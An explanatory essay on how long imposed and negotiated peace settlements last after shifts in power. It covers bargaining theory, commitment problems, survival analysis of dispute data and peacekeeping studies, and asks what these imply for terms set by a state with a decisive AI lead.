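# How long imposed and negotiated settlements last after power shifts, and what this means for terms set by an AI leader

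## What imposed and negotiated settlements are, and how their durability is measured

A state can gain power over a rival by beating it in war, arming faster or pulling ahead in a technology on which military strength depends. It can then impose a settlement, writing the terms alone and leaving the rival to accept them or face something worse. Or it can negotiate one, giving up part of what it could have won by force in exchange for terms the rival helped to shape.

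Political scientists disagree about whether imposed or negotiated settlements last longer. Maoz (1984), in *Peace by Empire?*, describes two models. In the "peace by empire" model, stability grows after decisive victories and imposed settlements, in which the victor subdues the loser. In the "prudence in victory" model, it grows after disputes that end evenly, because these leave the parties with the least grievance about the outcome. His sample of serious disputes between 1816 and 1976 favoured the first model, but he added that winners often had to start new disputes to keep what they had gained, so the answer depends a good deal on how durability is defined.

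### Dictated terms, bargained terms and the ground between

Later datasets follow Maoz's distinction between imposed and negotiated settlements. In an imposed settlement, one side dictates the terms and the other accepts them because refusing would be worse. In a negotiated settlement, both sides shape the terms, and either could have refused them with bearable consequences. Both sides usually sign either kind, so the loser's signature does not show which kind it is. The distinction depends on who decided what the situation would be after the conflict.

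Some imposed settlements go well beyond a list of concessions. In a foreign-imposed regime change, the victor replaces the loser's government, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. An unequal treaty, usually signed under military threat, binds one side to obligations the other does not share. The standard examples are the treaties Western powers extracted from China in the nineteenth century.

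Most real settlements are partly imposed and partly negotiated. By the summer of 1905 Japan had beaten Russia's army in Manchuria and sunk most of the fleet that Russia sent against it, but the war had nearly exhausted Japan's finances, so it could not dictate the terms of peace. At the talks in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, Russia gave up the southern half of Sakhalin and its leases in southern Manchuria but successfully refused to pay an indemnity.

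Ukraine is a current case. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (2025), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, observed that after almost four years of war neither side was close to a decisive victory and all the major parties seemed to expect some sort of negotiated settlement. Ukraine could refuse terms in such negotiations, but the invasion would have set much of the agenda. The role of force matters in law as well as in statistics. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state has procured by the threat or use of force in breach of the principles of the United Nations Charter, and *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* examines whether a peace negotiated after an invasion could be lawful.

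Researchers differ in how they classify settlements that are both negotiated and coerced. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement*, a statistical study, treats coerced negotiated settlements as a separate category. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Endings (MICend) Codebook, 1816-2014*, code whether the parties met in person for talks and, separately, whether one side had been defeated so badly that its leaders were asking for an agreement. The same confrontation can meet both criteria.

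*Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, a project that collected and coded the settlements that followed disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, counted 416 negotiated settlements. Its summary argues that existing tests measure whether negotiation took place, when they should measure whether the contested issue was removed from the two states' agendas. Two governments can negotiate for months and sign an agreement that leaves their dispute unresolved.

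### How a conflict ends, and what terms follow

The outcome of a conflict is how the fighting or dispute ended, whether in victory, yielding, stalemate or compromise. The settlement is the set of terms that followed, if any did. A state can win and then bargain, as Japan did, or yield to a threat without any written terms. A stalemated war can end in a detailed treaty or gradually stop without one. Outcomes and settlements are easy to confuse because a crushing victory often comes before dictated terms.

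Much of the evidence on how long settlements last comes from the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which lists the occasions between 1816 and 2014 when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It records each dispute's outcome and settlement separately. Because the two might have separate effects on the peace, a study that includes only one may attribute the other's effect to it. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) therefore analysed both together in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*. Fazal (2015), in *Interstate War Initiation and Termination (I-WIT) data set*, further divided outcomes into military and political results, since a state can win the battles without getting what it fought for.

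Researchers mostly work with the dyad, a pair of states or warring parties treated as one unit of analysis. In a war with many participants, giving every pair the same outcome and settlement can produce errors. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991, which ended in a military victory for the American-led coalition and an imposed settlement between the coalition and Iraq. The older data list Jordan on Iraq's side. The United States, Britain and France had threatened Jordan, but it took no military action and its disputes ended in stalemate. A program that pairs everyone on one side with everyone on the other would wrongly record that Jordan lost the war and accepted imposed terms.

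Only about 15 percent of disputes have more than two participants, but one of these can produce as many as 144 pairs. For these disputes, Maoz and colleagues compared their own hand-researched codes with those in two machine-made versions of the data. The agreement was very poor, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.22 for settlements and 0.19 and 0.02 for outcomes (1 would be perfect agreement). The data on wars also have errors. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz rechecked the project's ninety-five wars between states and concluded that more than 30 percent needed a correction to at least one key entry, whether the outcome, the initiator, the list of participants or the existence of the war.

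### Power that shifts before the terms, and power that shifts after them

A shift in power before the terms are set lets one side dictate them, and the weaker side signs because its alternatives have become so bad. If power shifts afterwards, the side that has gained strength has a reason to reopen the terms.

After Russia lost the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 barred it from keeping a war fleet on the Black Sea. Britain and France backed the clause. In 1870, while Prussia was defeating France, Russia announced that it would no longer observe the clause, and the powers agreed to drop it at a conference in London the next year. Political scientists call a state's effort to change terms it has accepted, by diplomacy or force, revisionism.

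The clause held as long as breaking it meant trouble with two great powers at once. During those years it came close to being what theorists call self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers keeping the terms to what it would get by breaking them. Whether terms are self-enforcing depends on the balance of power around them, so the same clause can be self-enforcing in one decade and not in the next.

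A power shift that both sides can foresee can undermine a settlement from the start. This is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal because it will later gain the power or the incentive to break it. The problem can apply equally to a loser that is recovering and to a winner that offers generous terms while its lead is still growing.

### Measuring how long a peace lasts

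Peace duration is the time from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same parties. Measuring it requires defining what counts as a conflict and when one has ended.

The peace between the United States and Iraq after 1991 lasted twelve years, until the invasion of 2003, if only wars count as breaking it. If every use of force counts, it lasted less than two, because American aircraft bombed Iraqi missile sites in January 1993. Here too the winner used force to enforce its terms, which is the pattern that Maoz noticed. A count of broken peaces does not by itself distinguish a loser's revolt from a winner's enforcement.

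The end date is just as hard to define. Under the Correlates of War Project's traditional rule, a dispute ends at its last military incident if six months then pass without another, or on the date of an agreement if the sides reach one within those six months. Gibler and Miller object that the rule mixes two kinds of ending, and they record the last incident and the agreement separately. The rule also means that a four-month lull without an agreement is not recorded as peace if a new incident then occurs over the same issue in the same place, because that incident extends the old dispute. Such choices can change findings. When *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* re-ran an earlier analysis on only those settlements that had survived six months without reciprocated violence, promises of territorial autonomy appeared much less valuable.

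It is also hard to measure how long a typical peace lasts when some have not ended. Suppose a researcher has data on ten. Six broke down, in years 1, 2, 2, 5, 8 and 12, and the other four were still intact when the data stopped, after 4, 10, 15 and 20 years. The six that broke down lasted 5 years on average, but that figure leaves out most of the longest-lasting ones. Counting the other four as if they ended when the data stopped raises the average to 7.9 years, which is still too low because they had not ended.

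Survival analysis avoids both mistakes. Medical statisticians use it to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. For each year, it measures what share of the peaces still running and under observation broke down. This gives the hazard, which is the chance that a peace breaks down in a given period if it has lasted until then.

| Year | Peaces still running and observed | Broke down that year | Hazard | Estimated share of peaces surviving |
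|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 58% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 47% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 31% |

No peace broke in the years the table leaves out, so the hazard in those years was zero. Between years 2 and 5 the number under observation falls from nine to six, although only two peaces broke. The third was four years old when the data stopped, so it counts as a survivor for four years and then leaves the calculation without counting as a failure. Statisticians call such a case censored. The last column is the product of the shares that survived each year, so 90 percent times seven-ninths gives 70 percent. The estimate drops below half in year 8, which makes 8 years a much better estimate than 5 of how long a typical peace lasts. The bottom row is based on only three peaces, too few to be reliable.

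Quackenbush and Venteicher applied this kind of analysis to the periods of peace that followed 2,973 dyadic disputes between 1816 and 2001, and found imposed settlements the most stable. This means that, among peaces that have lasted equally long, the imposed ones are less likely to break next. It does not show that imposition caused the stability. A victor strong enough to dictate terms may also be too strong for the loser to challenge, whatever the terms. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases that got one kind of settlement already differed from the cases that got the other.

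Peace duration also misses terms that lapse without a war. Russia rejected the Black Sea terms of the 1856 Treaty of Paris in 1870 without fighting Britain or France, so by this measure the settlement did not fail, although its most humiliating term had lasted only fourteen years. Losers can also drop out of the data. Germany and Japan did not count as independent states for some years after 1945, and at least one analysis of imposed settlements omits them for that reason, although they are the two cases people cite most often in favour of dictating terms.

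### More stalemates, and the case of an AI lead

Over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, disputes between states increasingly ended in stalemate rather than in an imposed or negotiated settlement. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, estimated that 55 percent of the interstate wars fought between 1940 and 1990 ended at the bargaining table, against only 20 percent of civil wars. Fazal has argued that states now avoid concluding peace treaties because a treaty would admit that they had been at war and expose them to liability under the laws of war. Much of the evidence about imposed settlements is therefore old, and comes from a world in which a defeated state might lose its provinces or its existence.

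Some governments fear that AI could make lopsided power common again. A country far ahead of the others in AI would have to decide whether to dictate terms to its rivals or bargain with them, and whether dictated terms would hold. The extreme version of such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for one actor to secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and to keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), who use a similar definition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that any country could achieve one. If the lead lasted, the weaker side would never get a good moment to reopen the terms, like the one that a later shift in power gave Russia in 1870. If the lead faded after some years, dictated terms would be as vulnerable as the Black Sea clause was. Bargaining before the lead arrives is also difficult, because promises the leader makes today,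 and penalties that look large today, may not restrain it once AI has made it far stronger and richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A rival that expects it may see little point in a negotiated deal and may consider attacking first.

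## Bargaining theory: when the losing side keeps to the terms

Whether a settlement survives a change in power depends on what each side could get by breaking it. The usual way of working that out comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which tries to explain why states fight at all. War harms both sides, so two governments that can both foresee its likely result should be able to agree on something close to that result beforehand and avoid the harm.

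### Terms that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B dispute something they can divide in any proportion, such as a stretch of territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets p − a from a war and B gets 1 − p − b. A therefore prefers any share larger than p − a to war, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + b. Since both costs are above zero, there are always divisions that both sides prefer to war, and these make up the bargaining range.

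In Fearon's example, two people have to split 100 dollars, and each can instead pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of getting all of it. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars on average, so neither should accept less than 30. Every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better for both than a fight.

The argument assumes that the states do not like gambling with their survival and that they can divide whatever they are arguing about. The second assumption is weaker for peace terms. Governments can make up for an awkward division with money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. But Fearon grants that nationalism has made trading territory much harder for leaders than it was for princes.

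The cost figures measure losses from fighting, such as deaths and money, relative to how much a state values what it hopes to gain. A government that cares intensely about a lost province therefore has a low cost in this sense, even if war would do it great damage. National feeling can enter the model this way.

### The loser's condition

Now suppose the war is over and the settlement leaves the loser with s out of 100. Let p be the loser's chance of winning a new war and c its cost of fighting one. A new war is worth 100p − c to it on average, so it keeps the terms as long as

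s ≥ 100p − c

The terms hold until p passes (s + c)/100. If s, p and c are the same, a dictated treaty holds exactly as well as a bargained one, so imposition can only matter by changing those numbers. A winner that dictates will usually leave the loser a smaller s. It may also be able to hold p down by disarming the loser or taking its fortresses, and it may lower c by making the loser angrier.

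If c = 15, harsh terms that leave the loser 10 hold until its chance of winning passes 0.25, and generous terms that leave it 30 hold until that chance passes 0.45. If the chance is 0.10 when the sides sign and rises by 0.03 a year as the loser rebuilds, the harsh terms last 5 years and the generous ones about 11.7. If the loser never recovers, both last indefinitely, and a winner that offered the generous terms has given up 20 without making the settlement last longer.

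Generous terms may also help the loser recover faster, since it can rearm sooner if it keeps its industry and pays no reparations. If its chance of winning rises by 0.07 a year under the generous terms and by 0.03 under the harsh ones, both settlements last 5 years, so generosity no longer makes the settlement last longer.

These figures depend heavily on how we measure the losses from war. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), fighting destroys a fraction of the prize, so the loser becomes dissatisfied once its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction that would survive the war, exceeds its share under the settlement. If war destroys 15 percent of the prize, both settlements break down earlier.

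| Terms | Cost of a new war to the loser | Terms break when its chance of winning passes | Years they last if that chance rises 0.03 a year | Years if it rises 0.07 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (10) | Fixed at 15 | 0.25 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Generous (30) | Fixed at 15 | 0.45 | 11.7 | 5 |
| Harsh (10) | 15 percent of the prize | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Generous (30) | 15 percent of the prize | 0.35 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

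The switch weakens the harsh terms most. A weak loser expects to win little, so destroying 15 percent of the prize barely deters it, whereas it bears a fixed cost whether it wins or loses. The fixed cost is therefore more realistic for a losing state that would face bombing and occupation either way. Still, the number of years is only as reliable as the guess about c, which nobody can observe.

The condition also leaves out whether the winner would be willing to offer the terms. At signing, the winner has a 0.90 chance of winning another round. If fighting that round would also subtract 15 from its payoff, fighting on is worth 75 to it, so it has no immediate reason to leave the loser more than 25. The generous terms are outside the bargaining range at that point, and a winner would offer them only for the sake of later years.

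Even then, the winner could do better by starting with the harsh terms and giving ground as the loser recovers. In year 8 the loser's chance of winning is 0.34, and a share of 19 is enough to satisfy it. It does not need 30 until late in year 12. Until then, a winner that always revised the terms in time would give up less each year than one that had been generous from the start. On this reasoning, the case for generosity depends on the danger that revisions go wrong.

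### Why revising the terms is dangerous

Werner (1999), in *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, argued that changes in what the sides could expect from another war threaten peace more than the unresolved issues or lack of enforcement that other explanations emphasized. Once the balance of power has moved, the terms no longer match it, and whichever side has gained, whether it won or lost the war, has a reason to renegotiate for more. Her argument implies that imposed terms should last where they also freeze the balance of power, but that imposition alone does not make them more durable.

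A demand for new terms does not always lead to war. Britain and France let Russia drop the Black Sea clause without a fight. In Fearon's model this should normally happen, because even after power shifts there is still a bargaining range, a set of terms that both sides prefer to war.

One reason the two governments may miss a peaceful bargain is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has an incentive to misrepresent them. A recovering loser gets a better revision of the terms if it looks stronger than it is. The winner knows this, so it discounts the loser's claims, even the true ones. Fearon concludes that talking may not settle a disagreement about strength or resolve without a real risk of war.

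Every revision therefore carries some danger, and generous terms delay the first one. In the example with a fixed cost and a recovery of 0.03 a year, the winner gives up 20 a year and gets nearly seven more years before the loser has a reason to reopen the settlement. Whether this is worthwhile for the winner depends on how likely each renegotiation is to end in war, which the model does not include.

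### The commitment problem

War can also break out when both sides know everything, because the winner can foresee the loser's recovery. In Fearon's version of the model that runs over many periods, A's chance of winning a war is low now and will be higher from the next period onwards. Once A is stronger, it will demand whatever its new strength can get, and it cannot commit now to demanding less. The most it can offer B is the whole prize for the current period, followed by permanently poor terms. If the coming shift is large enough, B does better to attack while it still has the advantage.

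In this story, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack by A. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who ran serious risks of a general war partly because they expected Russian power to keep growing. Russia might never have attacked, but a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with Austria's.

Powell worked out how large the shift has to be. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to attack when

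shift × (1 − d) > d

where the shift is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. With 15 percent destruction, the rise has to exceed about 0.18. With 30 percent it has to exceed 0.43. More generally, bargaining can fail when one side's gain in power within a single period is larger than the total that the two sides save by not fighting.

By this measure, a loser that gains 0.03 a year gives the winner no reason to attack in any one year, since the two can keep adjusting the terms. The winner may have a reason to attack if it can respond only at long intervals. If the winners were a coalition that could assemble only every six years, the loser would gain 0.18 between one chance to act and the next, which is just over the threshold. A sudden recovery, for example because the loser acquires a decisive weapon, has the same effect.

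Some terms themselves shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967, where giving up the territory would have left a state less able to resist the next demand. He builds on a model from an unpublished 1996 paper by Fearon, in which a state that gives ground in small steps never fights, because its rival sizes each demand so that conceding is no worse for the state than fighting. A single concession that changes the military balance sharply can lead to war. If war destroys 15 percent of the prize, the balance must again jump by about 0.18 for this to happen in Powell's version.

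In imposed settlements, disarmament clauses and the surrender of fortresses are concessions of this kind. A loser that hands over its army cannot be sure that the winner will not demand more later, so it may keep fighting even after its chances have become poor. If it does sign and disarm, its chance of winning a new war falls and stays low, and the terms become easier to enforce. So the clauses a loser is most reluctant to accept also do the most to make it keep the rest of the treaty. Rivals of an AI leader whose advantage was still growing would likewise be unable to trust that it would not demand more later, whatever it promised them.

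Fearon argues that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength so that its rival has no reason to attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too, as an example of this. A recovering loser could accept limits on its army for the same reason, so arms limits can be part of a negotiated settlement as well as an imposed one.

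### What it costs to keep the loser down

In the models so far, fighting is expensive but staying ready to fight costs nothing. Powell also considers states that have to pay for their armies every year. If the arms needed to deter an attack cost more over the years than a war would destroy, at least one side prefers to fight and end the expense. He quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterring the Soviet Union would work, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

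In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) build a model around this cost. Two countries contest a resource over two periods. Each decides how much of its own holding to turn into arms, and then they settle or fight. If they settle, their relative arms determine how they divide what is left, they can trade, and they must arm and bargain again in the next period. If they fight, war destroys part of the resource and ends trade permanently, but the winner holds everything in the second period and no longer needs arms.

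If two equal countries have 100 units between them in each period, gain nothing from trade, and value both periods equally, the paper's formulas imply that under a settlement each spends 25 units on arms per period and has 25 left to consume, or 50 over the two periods. A country that plans to attack while its rival arms for a settlement does best to spend about 46 on arms. That gives it a 65 percent chance of winning and an expected return of about 84 if war destroys nothing. War would have to destroy roughly 40 percent of the resource to make attacking worse than settling. If both countries plan for war, each arms to its limit and can expect at most 50, which is no more than it would get by settling.

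In the model, decisive victory might produce a longer peace than compromise because the winner has removed its rival and can stop arming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also find that settlement is more likely to be stable when war is very destructive and when countries care little about the future. The second finding is surprising because most theories of cooperation predict that patience helps. Here, a patient country gives more weight to the arms it would no longer have to buy after a victory.

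Countries that trade have more reason to settle, because war would end the trade. When war is moderately destructive and the countries gain little from trading with each other, an armed peace is stable only if one country starts with much more of the resource than the other. The smaller country cannot build many arms, so keeping the peace takes few resources, and the larger country would save little by destroying the smaller one. An unequal settlement can therefore be more stable than an equal one.

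All of this assumes that losing one war puts a country out of contention for good, which the paper itself calls an extreme assumption. Few defeats have that effect. Iraq lost as badly in 1991 as a state can without being occupied, yet the United States was bombing it again within two years to enforce the terms.

### How fighting can make a settlement possible

A theory that blames wars on commitment problems also has to explain how those wars end. If neither side could trust a deal before the war, it is not obvious why either could trust one afterwards. Destroying the loser would remove the problem, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, find that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory.

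In their model, two sides hold stocks of resources and dispute a prize. In each round they can agree on a division, and then each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to attack. Each battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one of them to collapse. A side that attacks while the other has stood down runs no risk of collapse in that battle, and the temptation to do this breaks early agreements. Continued fighting reduces what a surprise attack can gain, until the threat of a few more battles is enough to deter one and peace becomes possible.

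One of their examples gives each side 30 units and sets the prize at 12. Each side loses 1 unit per battle, and each battle carries an 18 percent chance that one side collapses. If neither does, they fight twelve battles and settle in the thirteenth round, leaving each with 24. Either would have done better by conceding the entire prize at the start and keeping its 30. The chance that both survive twelve battles is only about 9 percent, so nearly all wars in this example would end with one side's collapse.

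Another result is that the two sides' wish for peace makes agreements harder to keep. Both know they will settle as soon as they can, so neither can credibly threaten to punish a surprise attack with a fight to the finish. An agreement that would hold if both sides believed that threat therefore fails.

In the model, terms imposed after a total collapse hold because the loser has nothing left to fight with. Short of collapse, peace is easiest to reach when the two sides could hold out for about equally long, since a weak opponent can inflict losses on an attacker only for a short time. Garfinkel and Syropoulos, by contrast, find that inequality helps to stabilise an armed peace. The results differ because a weak rival is easy to finish off in the first model, while in the second, living with one takes few resources. A winner that has left a beaten rival standing faces both considerations.

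The game also ends when the sides make peace, so it leaves out what happens when they rebuild. If exhaustion made an agreement safe, recovery should make it less safe, and the terms again depend on s, p and c.

### The argument from legitimacy

These models leave out whether the loser finds the terms acceptable in themselves. Henry Kissinger (1957) considered this the most important factor in his book *A World Restored*, a study of how European statesmen rebuilt the international order after Napoleon. He called an order legitimate, though not necessarily just, when all the major powers accept its basic arrangements, at least to the point that none is dissatisfied enough to want to overturn it. He contrasted a peace meant to make the enemy unable to fight again with one meant to remove its wish to fight. In the loser's condition, the first changes p, and the second changes s and c.

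John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a winner might choose to hold back. A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, go home, or tie itself into institutions that limit its own power and give weaker states a say. He calls the last option strategic restraint. The winner takes less now, and in return the weaker states comply more willingly, so the order takes less effort to enforce. Institutions are also hard to leave once states have built their policies around them, so the order may outlive the power that created it. Ikenberry expects this to work best among democracies, whose politics other governments can observe and influence.

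Generous terms give the winner less but can save on enforcement. In the earlier example, the harsh terms give the winner 90 and the generous ones 70, so the winner does at least as well each year under the generous terms only if the harsh ones cost at least 20 more to enforce. A garrison in a hostile country could cost that much, but a few inspectors in a country that has stopped resisting would cost far less.

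Bargaining theorists can account for most of this. If breaking the generous terms would also shut the loser out of institutions worth 10 to it, its cost of a new war rises from 15 to 25, and the terms hold until its chance of winning reaches 0.55. At the fast recovery rate of 0.07 a year, the generous terms then last 6.4 years instead of 5, so they again slightly outlast the harsh terms, which last 5. This result depends on whether the loser values the institutions that much.

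Ikenberry's argument is weakest where it relies on the winner's promise of restraint. That promise reassures a loser only if the winner will keep it when it no longer needs to, and Powell's reasoning about commitment applies to winners too. Institutions can make breaking the promise more damaging to the winner, but a winner whose power keeps growing may eventually be willing to accept the damage.

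The two approaches disagree most about a loser that stays weak. By the bargaining condition, harsh terms should hold for as long as the weakness lasts. Kissinger and Ikenberry would expect resistance anyway, because a state with little hope of winning a war can still delay payments, hide weapons, shelter saboteurs and look for allies. Some of that resistance may come from a dislike of unfair terms, which bargaining experiments have tried to measure. Resistance makes the terms harder to enforce, and a winner that tires of enforcing them can let them lapse while the loser's chance of winning a war is still 0.10.

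## Statistical studies of peace after wars and disputes between states

Bargaining theory alone cannot show whether imposed settlements outlast negotiated ones, because the answer depends on how fast losers recover and how much effort winners will put into holding them down. Since the 1980s, political scientists have looked for the answer in the record of past conflicts. Studies covering disputes of every size have mostly found that imposed settlements last longest. Researchers who study only wars disagree about whether the written terms matter at all, and about whether a victor gains more by replacing the loser's government.

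### Disputes of every size

Maoz drew a random sample of disputes. He called a period stable if the states avoided both violence and confrontations that could easily have turned violent, which is a stricter test than the absence of war. Later stability had a statistically significant relationship, meaning one unlikely to be due to chance, with who had won or lost and with how the dispute had ended for the pair, including disputes that the two states never resolved.

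Senese and Quackenbush (2003), in *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict*, proposed an explanation for the advantage of imposed settlements and tested it with a survival analysis of disputes up to 1992. They argued that after an imposed settlement only the loser wants to change the terms, so peace requires only that the winner deter the loser. After a compromise or no settlement, both sides may want more, so each has to deter the other and peace can fail in more ways. As they predicted, peace lasted longer after imposed settlements than after negotiated ones or none.

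Their prediction holds only if negotiated settlements usually leave at least one government on each side wanting more. If the terms leave both sides content, neither has to deter the other, and the peace should be safer than a dictated one. The assumption is plausible for talks that stop the fighting without settling the dispute behind it.

Quackenbush and Venteicher extended the analysis to 2001. They studied recurrence because later disputes between the same two states tend to be more severe than earlier ones. Once they accounted for the type of settlement, the type of outcome had no significant effect on how long peace lasted. They found no evidence that peace lasted longer after a victory without an imposed settlement than after a draw without any settlement.

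This is hard to reconcile with bargaining theory, in which a clear victory should help by itself because it shows both governments what another war would bring. Perhaps the terms matter more than the victory because they move a border or disarm the loser, whereas a winner that asks for nothing leaves the loser able to try again. Another possible explanation is that victory and imposition usually occur together, since only a side with the upper hand can dictate terms, and a statistical model has trouble separating their effects. In that case, "no significant effect" would mean only that the data were too weak to reveal one.

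Trade gives both partners a reason to keep the peace. But if a government fears losing trade, its partner can threaten to cut it off and may press its demands harder, so the two effects can cancel out. They seem to have done so between 1885 and 2000 among states whose last dispute had ended in a negotiated settlement or no settlement. Among states whose last dispute had ended in an imposed settlement, more trade was associated with longer peace.

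That finding comes from data on dyad-years, in which each pair of states counts once for every year observed. Imposed settlements account for 16.2 percent of the 24,623 dyad-years that followed disputes of all kinds, or roughly 4,000. These dyad-years were more peaceful than the others even when the analysis left out trade.

How much the loser depended on trade with the winner made no significant difference to the risk of a new dispute. The winner's dependence raised that risk when the loser depended on the trade very little and lowered it when the loser depended on it more. The winner was the more dependent side in 1,327 dyad-years and the loser in 2,058. Trade may therefore work mainly by giving the winner a reason to leave the settlement alone, rather than by reconciling the loser to its terms. This would make sense if, as Maoz found, winners often start the next dispute.

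### Whether the written agreement matters

Besides settling who gets what after a war, the two sides can agree to pull their armies back from the line, invite observers or ask a third country to guarantee the terms. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, tested whether these measures help keep the peace. Sceptics argue that agreements only reflect how likely the two sides already were to fight again, because the states that sign elaborate ones already intend to keep the peace.

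She used hazard analysis. To address the sceptical view, she controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was, the two sides' relative strength and other factors that affect the chances of peace from the start. Stronger agreements were still associated with longer peace. The measures that made a difference included demilitarized zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions where the former enemies settle complaints.

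The result for peacekeepers is the most surprising, since they carry light weapons or none and stay only with the consent of both sides. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) explains how they could stop much larger armies from fighting. A ceasefire depends on each side holding its fire as long as the other does and answering any attack at once. It can break down if a sudden attack looks advantageous, if one side doubts that it would notice an attack in time, or if a stray patrol sets off retaliation that neither government wanted.

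Peacekeepers cannot stop a determined army, but they can watch the ceasefire line, which makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. They can also judge who shot first when each side blames the other, which matters to a government that depends on foreign aid. After a small incident, a leader can complain to them instead of having to either look weak or shoot back. A government's decision to let them in is also evidence about its intentions, because a government that plans to attack has a reason to refuse.

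The raw figures, however, make war look much more likely to resume with peacekeepers than without them. By the time Fortna wrote, international personnel had deployed between almost three-quarters of the pairs of states that had fought each other since the Second World War, and in over half of the cases with peacekeepers the same two states eventually went to war again. Fortna answers that one also has to look at where peacekeepers go. The table uses invented figures to show how peacekeepers could reduce the risk of another war everywhere and still look harmful in the total.

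| Pairs of former enemies | With peacekeepers | War returned | Without peacekeepers | War returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hostile | 55 | 33 (60%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Less hostile | 20 | 2 (10%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All | 75 | 35 (47%) | 25 | 8 (32%) |

Once she allowed for this kind of selection, Fortna found that peacekeeping significantly raised the chance that peace would last. Her correction depends on how well hostility was measured. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions. Werner's 1999 study found that third-party enforcement, including peacekeeping, was associated with more war, though Werner noted that outsiders may offer guarantees where peace is most precarious. Diehl, Reifschneider and Hensel found that UN involvement had no significant effect on whether conflict recurred. Fortna objects that they also controlled for the level of UN involvement, which was what they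 were trying to assess.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accepted that measures like these can help but argued that they often cannot preserve a settlement when one side expects to get better terms by fighting. In terms of the loser's condition, a demilitarized zone or a guarantee increases the losses a new war would bring, but those added losses will not deter the loser if its share is far enough below what it could expect to win.

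They supported this with two results. Ceasefires reached under third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires also lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles. If one army keeps winning, both governments learn roughly what another war would bring and can set the terms to match. If the front moves back and forth, each can believe it was about to do better when the fighting stopped.

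A side that wins battles consistently can also dictate terms. An imposed settlement might therefore last mainly because the war made the right terms obvious, and a negotiated settlement after an equally lopsided war might last just as long.

*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) compares diplomatic, economic and military pressure by outsiders, using every case among the ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. It defines pressure as any threat or penalty that an outsider directs at one or both sides to stop the fighting. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down, and military pressure with longer peace. Economic pressure made no difference in the long run, but its separate effect is hard to isolate because most of it coincided with diplomatic sanctions.

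Her explanation is that any pressure leaves at least one side with terms that do not match what it could have won, which gives that side a reason to reopen them. Only the most damaging kinds of pressure also make another war so destructive that the unhappy side would rather renegotiate than fight. Because outsiders choose which wars to interfere in, she also matched each ceasefire that had come under pressure with a similar one that had not, and the results held.

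The war in Ukraine has some of the features that these researchers link to short-lived peace. In 2022 Russia failed to take Kyiv and then lost ground around Kharkiv and Kherson, and in 2023 a Ukrainian counteroffensive achieved little, so neither side could tell from the battles who would win. In 2025 the United States pushed for a settlement by briefly suspending military aid to Ukraine and, later that year, putting sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies. Werner and Yuen's findings imply that a ceasefire obtained in this way would be fragile. Pechenkina's findings imply that its durability would depend on whether the pressure also made a new war much more costly, which a cut-off in aid does for Ukraine but not for Russia. Fortna's results suggest that a demilitarized zone and a firm guarantee would still help a ceasefire last.

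### Replacing the loser's government

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to every period of peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. They tested many possible influences, including international institutions, what the war had revealed about each side's strength, later changes in the balance of power and the history of conflict between the two states. Peace lasted longer after wars that ended in foreign-imposed regime change. The strength of the ceasefire agreement had almost no effect.

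The effect of regime change faded over time if the victor installed a puppet ruler, but not if it set up a democracy. Most survival models assume that a feature of the settlement changes the hazard by the same proportion every year, so researchers can detect this difference only if they let the effect vary over time.

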